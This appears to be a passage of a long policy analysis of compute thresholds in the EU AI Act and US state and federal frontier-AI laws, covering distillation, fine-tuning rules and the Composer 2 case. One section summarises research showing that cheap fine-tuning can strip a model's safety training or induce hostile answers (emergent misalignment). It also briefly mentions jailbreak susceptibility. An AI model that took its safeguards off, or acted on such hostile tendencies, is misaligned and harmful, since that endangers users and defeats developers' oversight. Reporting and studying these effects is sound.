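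Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. That is almost four times the EU's threshold but well below the American threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens.

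Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction goes into the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's guidelines accept either method, according to the law firm BCLP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. If the chips achieved a third of that for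 95 days, the training run used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which again matches Epoch AI's estimate.

Outsiders often lack the inputs for both methods. In those cases, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it tested this approach on models with known compute. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with low precision, and an underestimate by a factor of 2.2 would put the model above 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold is more precise than a word like "assist", but regulators still rely on the developer's calculation because no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

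### The three state laws

California's law, which has applied since January 2026, covers only foundation models. To count as one, a model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model built only to predict protein structures would not be covered, whatever its size. This exclusion has had little effect so far, because Epoch AI searched for very large models in biology, audio and game-playing and found none above even 10^25.

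A model's compute total includes any later training by its developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The $500 million revenue test for a "large frontier developer" is based on the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a big company's AI subsidiary can't count as small.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same two tests, as does Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* named California, New York and Illinois as the states with enacted laws.

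New York's and California's laws differ in coverage even though their tests match. New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, while California doesn't, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

New York and Illinois follow California in giving smaller frontier developers lighter duties. These developers must publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit as well.

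| Law or bill | Compute test | Test for stricter duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million revenue in the previous year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | The same | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | The same | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
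| Federal FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months | Bill |

### The federal bill

Congress has not enacted a definition of a frontier model. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its frontier definition matched California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years.

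In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold but changes the company test. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Large developers need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also faces assessments by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

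Four imaginary companies show the effect. Each has trained a model above 10^26, and its revenue is steady from year to year.

| Company | Revenue per year | AI spending over three years | Large under the state laws? | Large under the federal bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up living on investors' money | None | $2 billion | No | No |
| Growing AI lab | $200 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
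| Industrial group | $50 billion | $600 million | Yes | No |
| Technology giant | $100 billion | $60 billion | Yes | Yes, and very large |

The federal test seems better suited to the growing lab, whose sales are a poor guide to the model it can afford to train. But a developer has to meet both conditions, so the start-up stays outside the stricter tier until it has sales. The industrial group's position is more debatable because it can easily afford a safety framework, which is one reason for a revenue test, but spends much less on AI than the lab does.

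The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The department must review them at least every two years, and it is supposed to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. When setting them, it must consider progress in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers build the same capability with less compute, which would often be a reason to lower a threshold. So the department could find that a dangerous type of model had fallen below 10^26 and have no power to bring it back under the bill.

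Oddly, the bill also takes its definition of artificial intelligence from 15 U.S.C. 9401, which has the old closed list of outputs, while SB 53 uses newer, open-ended wording. The sponsors plainly mean to cover chatbots, so a court would probably read the federal definition to include them, but the newer wording would remove the doubt.

### What New York removed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, counted a model as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. The act also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. It identified large developers by compute instead of revenue.

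When Hochul signed that version, she objected that it put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The changes removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and added California's revenue test. Not all secondary sources reflect these changes. In July, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gave the $100 million floor as New York's rule.

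The two deletions have opposite effects. Without the cost floor, the law covers more models, and the difference will grow as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs about $69 million, which is below New York's old floor. As prices fall, it takes more compute to reach a cost floor, while more developers can afford a run with a fixed number of operations.

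Removing the distillation clause and adding a revenue test both narrowed the law. A start-up with an expensive model and no sales could have counted as a large developer under the old test, but it cannot under the new one. Companies that work in both states can now use one set of definitions, which saves them legal fees, but they would have saved just as much if California had adopted New York's original definitions.

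### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act uses compute twice, first to help decide whether a model is a general-purpose AI model. That status brings duties such as providing documentation to companies that build on the model. The Act gives no compute threshold for this decision. The Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP in a working paper and raised the figure to 10^23 in its final *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes.

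A model meets the Commission's criterion if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large data set takes roughly that much compute, according to the trade publication PPC Land. By the formula above, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The Commission looked at eight reference models that had 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

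This is only an indication, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows exceptions in both directions. A large model that only transcribes speech might lack the generality the Act requires, while a smaller model with a wide range of abilities might qualify. The Stack reported that when the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models with that much training compute and another 126 that possibly had it.

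The EU AI Act itself sets the second threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has these capabilities. Its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, regardless of revenue.

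A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. It can contest the presumption by showing that its model is much less capable than the leading ones. For example, a company that finishes a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 will have used about as much compute as OpenAI did for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The company could submit test results showing that its model is far behind the current leaders, and the Commission could accept or reject the argument. American state law has no such procedure, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model no matter how badly it performs.

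The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission could use this power to designate a model like DeepSeek-V3, which is at a third of the threshold.

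Designation makes the EU's compute threshold less decisive than the American one. A developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations can't be sure of staying outside the stricter rules, and officials have to build a case for each model they designate.

### Distillation

In distillation, the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost.

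Suppose the teacher is a frontier model with 400 billion parameters, and the student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens that the teacher wrote. Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the American threshold of 10^26. The teacher performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so writing the tokens takes another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is still far below the threshold, and the student would exceed it only if the teacher's own training were also counted.

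The state laws probably don't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. They add up the compute used for the original run and for any later changes that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", and a student that starts with fresh weights is a new model, not an altered version of the teacher. If the teacher's developer makes the student, the company is still a frontier developer but does not have to publish a transparency report for the student. If another company makes it, that company may have no obligations under these laws. New York's deleted clause addressed this issue.

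In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used for the original model as part of a distilled model's compute (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The same goes for quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. These smaller versions are therefore still general-purpose models if the original was one. The rule is easiest to apply when one company makes both models, because a company that distils another company's model may not know how much compute the original took.

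There are decent reasons to leave distilled "student" models out. They usually perform worse than their teachers on some tasks, and they are hard to define. Chatbot text is now so common on the web that almost every new language model is trained on some of it, so a law would have to specify how much makes a model "distilled". But a student that keeps its teacher's knowledge of virology carries that part of the teacher's risk, and it is cheaper to run and easier to copy.

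### Computation at the time of use

Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model after it is trained. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Both methods use more computation per question without adding to the training total.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming task in 5% of attempts, and the user has software that recognises a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A compute threshold classifies the model the same way whether it gets one attempt or 50. Extra attempts help less when the model repeats the same mistake or when correct answers are hard to recognise.

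Ansari found that none of the EU's threshold, Biden's order or the UK's voluntary code addresses the computation a model uses when answering. To illustrate the possible scale, he gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length.

The computation a model uses to produce each answer does not count towards the compute threshold anywhere. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, is part of training, and SB 53 expressly counts it. The distinction matters because developers have changed where they use compute. According to Transformer, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, because OpenAI could improve the model more cheaply in later stages. Those stages still count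 towards the 10^26 threshold in the American states, so GPT-5's statutory total could be well above its pretraining figure.

### How many models are above the threshold?

The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. That May, Epoch AI projected how many would follow by extrapolating from trends in spending, chip prices and the number of notable models. The projection included a cautious and an aggressive scenario.

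| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

These figures include only publicly known models that meet Epoch AI's notability criteria. They also group all versions from one training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one model. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

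*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research organisation GovAI, gives broadly similar results. Its 90% ranges for the end of 2028 are 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and 103 to 306 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

These forecasts are hard to check because many developers no longer publish enough information to estimate their training compute. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Yet it also estimated that compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Either growth has slowed or, more likely, a developer has done a larger run without disclosing the figures. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about 17 months.

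### Too many models or too few?

The best argument for a compute threshold is still that developers can tell in advance whether they are covered. A company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows that it falls outside the state laws but inside the EU's presumption. A threshold also exempts thousands of developers whose models nobody suspects of enabling a disaster. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended its tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

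The Center for Data Innovation worries that a rule for a handful of models will soon apply to a couple of hundred, many of them harmless, and that audits and reports will work like a tax. That worry is somewhat exaggerated in the United States, where the heaviest duties apply to companies with large revenues. Two hundred models might also come from only a few dozen companies. A small frontier developer mostly has to publish facts it would put in its release notes anyway.

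The objection is stronger in Europe, where the systemic-risk duties apply regardless of a provider's revenue. Epoch AI's list of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold includes several that only just passed it, such as Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more would probably pass it within months. The rebuttal procedure can exempt some of these models from the duties, but only one at a time.

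Thresholds also miss some models, and the American laws are weaker than the EU's at catching them. No official in California can designate a model the way the Commission can. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training) than similar American models. A model with weak safeguards can help to cause a catastrophe only if it also has the dangerous knowledge. The catastrophic risk assessments that the laws require would be one way to find out whether these models could do so, but the requirement doesn't cover them.

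Raising the threshold would cover fewer harmless models but miss more of the capable models trained with little compute, and lowering it would do the reverse. GovAI's forecast considers a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, but applying it would require reliable figures for the largest run, which outsiders lack. A model would also drop out of scope once a competitor's training run was more than ten times larger, even though the model would be no less able to help somebody make a pathogen.

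A moving threshold makes sense if the law aims to examine abilities that no earlier model had, because regulators and researchers have had time to study the older models. But if the law aims to control a fixed danger, such as expert help with weapons, a model worth regulating in 2026 is still worth regulating in 2029. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities takes the first approach, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones. The state laws define catastrophic risk in absolute terms but rely on a numerical threshold that stays the same while the technology changes.

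Article 51 lets the Commission change the EU's thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so the EU doesn't need to pass a new act to update them. The Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. California's technology department will report yearly from 2027 on whether the definitions need updating, and Illinois' emergency management agency will start recommending updates in 2029.

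## When does a fine-tuned model count as a new model?

System D, the open-weight model that a second company has fine-tuned, has two developers. The first did nearly all the training, and the second changed how the finished model behaves. A law based on training compute has to specify whether the second company has made a new model and whether the first company's compute counts towards that model's total.

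Recital 97 of the AI Act accepts that companies may fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but no article specifies how much change that takes. The European Commission answers this question in its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also contain the 10^23 criterion.

### The one-third rule

In the Commission's interpretation, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes compute as the sign of such a change:

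compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

Suppose the original version of D has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for a second company is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on one billion tokens, roughly the text of ten thousand books, takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of the threshold.

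The number of parameters is the same on both sides, so the comparison depends on the amount of training text. The second company would have to train D on more than five trillion tokens. On chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and cost $2 an hour, the billion-token job costs about $600, and reaching the threshold costs about $2.9 million.

The European Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number could cover a modest update to a very large model but not a thorough overhaul of a small one.

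If the second company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. D's original training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, so the lower figure would normally apply, and it is 63 times lower than a third of D's actual compute. A company that fine-tuned D on 100 billion tokens would use 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would be a provider if the original compute was unknown, but not if the developer had published it. Fine-tuners therefore have a reason to find out the original compute. This is easy for most open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and many developers publish the number of tokens.

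The guidelines do not specify whether several small modifications are counted together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total in case they are.

### What a new provider has to do

A company whose fine-tuned model counts as new takes on a provider's duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification, including the new training data, but not the history of the whole model. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

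The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. The second company must take on all the systemic-risk duties, including protecting the model against theft. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the model's risks.

It is sometimes unclear who modified a model. The furniture shop with the chat assistant might fine-tune its rented model through the developer's online service and never hold the weights. The European Commission suggests in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases, which would suggest that the developer, rather than the shop, modified the model.

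The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The one-third rule does not seem to have changed in 2026. In May, the European Commission's publication page still had the July 2025 text. Mayer Brown gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, but this is weak evidence of a revision, because it describes the same 10^23 criterion and one of the dates is exactly a year after the original publication. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has also published answers to common questions. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office explains in them that responsibility may shift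 with the level of modification and operational control over the resulting system.

### The original developer's later versions

The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the model's original developer. When the developer retrains its own model, the Commission counts the result as the same model, however much compute the retraining took. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the developer later builds on that run.

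artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that, under an earlier draft, a developer's modification of its own model would have produced a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute that marks a general-purpose model. At the draft's lower threshold, a third was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. D's original developer would have reached that with about eight billion tokens of fine-tuning, so routine updates could have created a series of legally separate models. Orrick notes that the final text rules this out.

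The final approach saves developers from repeating their paperwork, and it doesn't obviously reduce oversight, because they must keep the documentation current and, for models with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. Later training also counts toward the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model passes the threshold and the developer has to notify the Commission.

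The approach does affect when providers must comply. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027, and the Commission applies that deadline to a model's entire life. A version released in 2026 therefore seems to get the later deadline if its developer built it on a pretraining run whose first product came out in, say, May 2025. A competitor that released a similar model on the same day, but from a new pretraining run, would have to comply immediately.

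### Who is responsible for smaller changes?

Almost all fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold, and Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a slightly modified model complies. This implies that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. Orrick sees a possible exception when the company that modified the model releases it under its own name, because general EU product rules can treat that company as the maker.

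The original provider may not know about the changes, since the Act does not require fine-tuners to report them back. Orrick suggests that providers address this with contract clauses on reporting, audits and compensation for fines. This can work between a developer and a paying customer, but it is much harder for open weights, which anyone can download without signing anything. Adding conditions to the licence can also disqualify the developer from the Act's exemptions for open-source models, because a qualifying licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions but has not specified their wording.

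Voluntary documentation only partly makes up for this. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Nearly all had a model card (a page describing the model), and 75% had fields dedicated to safety, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy. Developers rarely disclosed in a standard way which other models had influenced theirs, for example by generating training text. A company choosing a model like D may therefore be unable to tell whether its tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from the original developer, the fine-tuner or a third model.

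### California's two clauses

SB 53 reaches a different result through two definitions read together. A frontier model's compute total includes the compute used for later changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. On its own, this definition might suggest that anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model counts as having used the whole total and becomes subject to the law.

The definition of a frontier developer prevents that, because it also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, compute that another company used does not count. If a start-up spends 10^21 operations fine-tuning a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, the result may still be a frontier model, but the start-up is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53. The original developer keeps its duties for the version it released.

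The two clauses can also produce a frontier model that has no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26, and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but neither company's share is. A court could avoid this by reading the second definition to include the inherited compute, since that definition refers back to the clause that adds the stages together. But the same reading would make every hobbyist who fine-tunes a frontier model a frontier developer, which the legislature surely didn't intend.

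For a developer's own models, California's approach is closer to the EU's. All of the developer's compute counts, and the developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The statute leaves developers to interpret that phrase.

### What SB 1047 would have done

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the version that legislators considered that June. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and whoever did the fine-tuning counted as a developer with the full set of duties.

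For an original model trained with just over 10^26 operations, SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold would have been close to the EU's, which is a third of the original's training compute. The gap grows with larger models. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, SB 1047's threshold would have been 3% of that total, while the EU's would be 33%. The bill would have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, change its threshold from 2027.

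SB 1047 also dealt with smaller modifications, which SB 53 does not. Its term "covered model derivative" included copies fine-tuned with less compute, unmodified copies, and copies with new tools attached. Before releasing the original model, its developer would have had to put in place reasonable safeguards against critical harm from the model and its derivatives. The developer would therefore have been responsible in advance for what low-compute fine-tuning might do, and developers of open-weight models would have had to answer, to some extent, for the actions of strangers. The bill limited this responsibility by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies that the developer itself controlled.

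The table shows whether a company that modifies somebody else's model would have duties as a provider or developer under each of the three rules.

| Original model | Modification | EU one-third rule | SB 53 | SB 1047, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 (D) | 4.2 × 10^20 | No | No | No |
| 6.3 × 10^24 (D) | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^21 | No | No | No, but the original developer must consider such copies |
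| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that the original models in its last four rows cost enough to meet SB 1047's $100 million condition.

### How little fine-tuning can change a model's safety

These thresholds all rest on the assumption that more compute means a more important change. That is a fair assumption for a model's knowledge and general ability, but a poor one for safety training, in which a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

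Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, for less than a dollar, undid much of its safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though by less. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect was weaker in some other models, and newer ones may resist it better. Still, the experiments show that a company can change a model's safety behaviour without meaning to and at almost no cost.

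Training a model of D's size on a million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP, one five-millionth of the model's one-third threshold. Lowering the threshold to a tenth or a hundredth would still not cover cases like this. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which compares possible thresholds, also notes that a compute threshold would miss small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards. A threshold based on the amount of training data would miss them too.

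### Why the Commission set the line so high

The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". The main reason for the high threshold is the burden that a lower one would put on small companies. Most businesses that fine-tune a model want it to know their products or write in their style, and a firm that spends $600 on training could easily spend more than that on documentation and legal advice. In its FAQ, the Commission presents the threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

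The Commission also argues that a modification above the threshold is likely to have used a lot of new data. This is a good argument for the duties on copyright and training content, because a company that adds five trillion tokens has far more to disclose than one that adds a thousand customer emails. It is less convincing for systemic risk, which can change without much new data.

Two things narrow the gap for the most capable models. First, the Commission argues that a developer cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that it can be expected to foresee those of smaller ones. A provider of a model with systemic risk could therefore have to consider low-compute fine-tuning in its own risk assessment. This does not apply to D, whose original developer does not have to make such an assessment. Second, the one-third figure is only an indication of the real test,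 which is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could in theory find that a low-compute modification met that test, but this looks unlikely because its FAQ describes the compute threshold as the specific circumstance in which a fine-tuner becomes a provider.

A rule could instead sort modifications by what they do. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, examines how regulation and liability should apply to modified models. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, insubstantial modifications include system prompts, connecting a model to a collection of documents, and fine-tuning with minor adjustments, while substantial ones include fine-tuning with larger adjustments, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking. Such a rule would cover the deliberate removal of safeguards, however little it cost. It would be harder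 to apply than a numerical threshold, because a company would have to decide whether its adjustments were minor, and the experiments on unintended effects suggest that the company might not know without testing the model.

### Composer 2

Composer 2, a commercial coding model, probably crosses the one-third line. Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI code editor, released it in March 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, without disclosing this. Cursor confirmed the origin after users noticed references to Kimi.

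Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes substantial further training. The company first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to work as a coding agent.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute used to train Composer 2 came from its base model, Moonshot's Kimi (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, or nine times the one-third threshold. Composer 2.5 started from the same base, and *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%, which makes Cursor's compute 17 times the threshold.

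These are company figures, and it is unclear what they include. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes to generating attempts that a grader then scores. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters, and it is debatable whether generating attempts qualifies. This may not matter, because even if eight-ninths of Cursor's compute for Composer 2 did not count, the company would still be at the threshold.

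On these figures, Cursor is the provider of a general-purpose model in the EU if it supplies Composer 2 there and the model is general enough to qualify. This is an interpretation of the guidelines, not a finding by the Commission. Cursor would have to document its modification, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data it added and appoint an EU representative. According to Orrick, the Commission's template for the public summary calls for information about modified models, so a completed summary would probably have disclosed the connection to Kimi, which users had to discover for themselves.

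Cursor might also have the heavier duties that come with the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Composer 2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. At that size, a base model trained on 13 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, the total was about 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained on more than 13 trillion tokens, so a total above the threshold is plausible. The Commission includes the compute behind inherited weights in this total, but here too, whether the model reaches the threshold depends on how much of Cursor's compute counts.

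Moonshot remains the provider of Kimi K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, the model would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it is probably below the systemic-risk threshold. Depending on its licence, Moonshot may then qualify for the open-source exemptions and need only a copyright policy and a training summary. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted a clause that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. The Commission accepts licences that require credit but rejects ones that restrict use above a certain scale. This clause applies only above a certain scale, but it requires credit rather than restricting use, so it is probably acceptable.

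Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. This partnership may settle what Cursor owed Moonshot under the licence, but a private agreement does not remove a provider's duties to the public under the AI Act.

Cursor would almost certainly have no obligations for Composer 2 under California's SB 53. The law would apply only if Cursor's own training exceeded 10^26 operations, which is about 520 trillion tokens for a model with 32 billion active parameters.

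## Are agents and products built on another company's model covered?

The maker of system E, the coding agent, trains nothing, whereas Cursor trained part of the model it sold. It writes a scaffold, sends requests to another company's model over the internet, and sells the combination under its own name. Compute thresholds and the EU's one-third rule are based on training compute, and the maker uses none, so its obligations depend on rules about systems.

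### Where the model ends

Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and similar terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and similar terms. Many of the model definitions describe a model only as part of a system, or define only one type of model. The AI Act, for example, defines a general-purpose AI model without defining an AI model.

The older meaning of "model" also fits agents badly. In Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, an agent's model is its knowledge of how the world works. It might predict that food will spoil in a closed fridge, but another part of the agent decides whether to open the door. In E, the language model makes the decisions. The OECD's definitions changed accordingly. In 2022 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings, and in 2024 as the core component that turns inputs into outputs.

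E's maker contributes no trained parameters, so everything it adds is on the system side of the boundary that Sun and colleagues propose. This includes the standing instructions, tools, memory and the passwords that let E change files.

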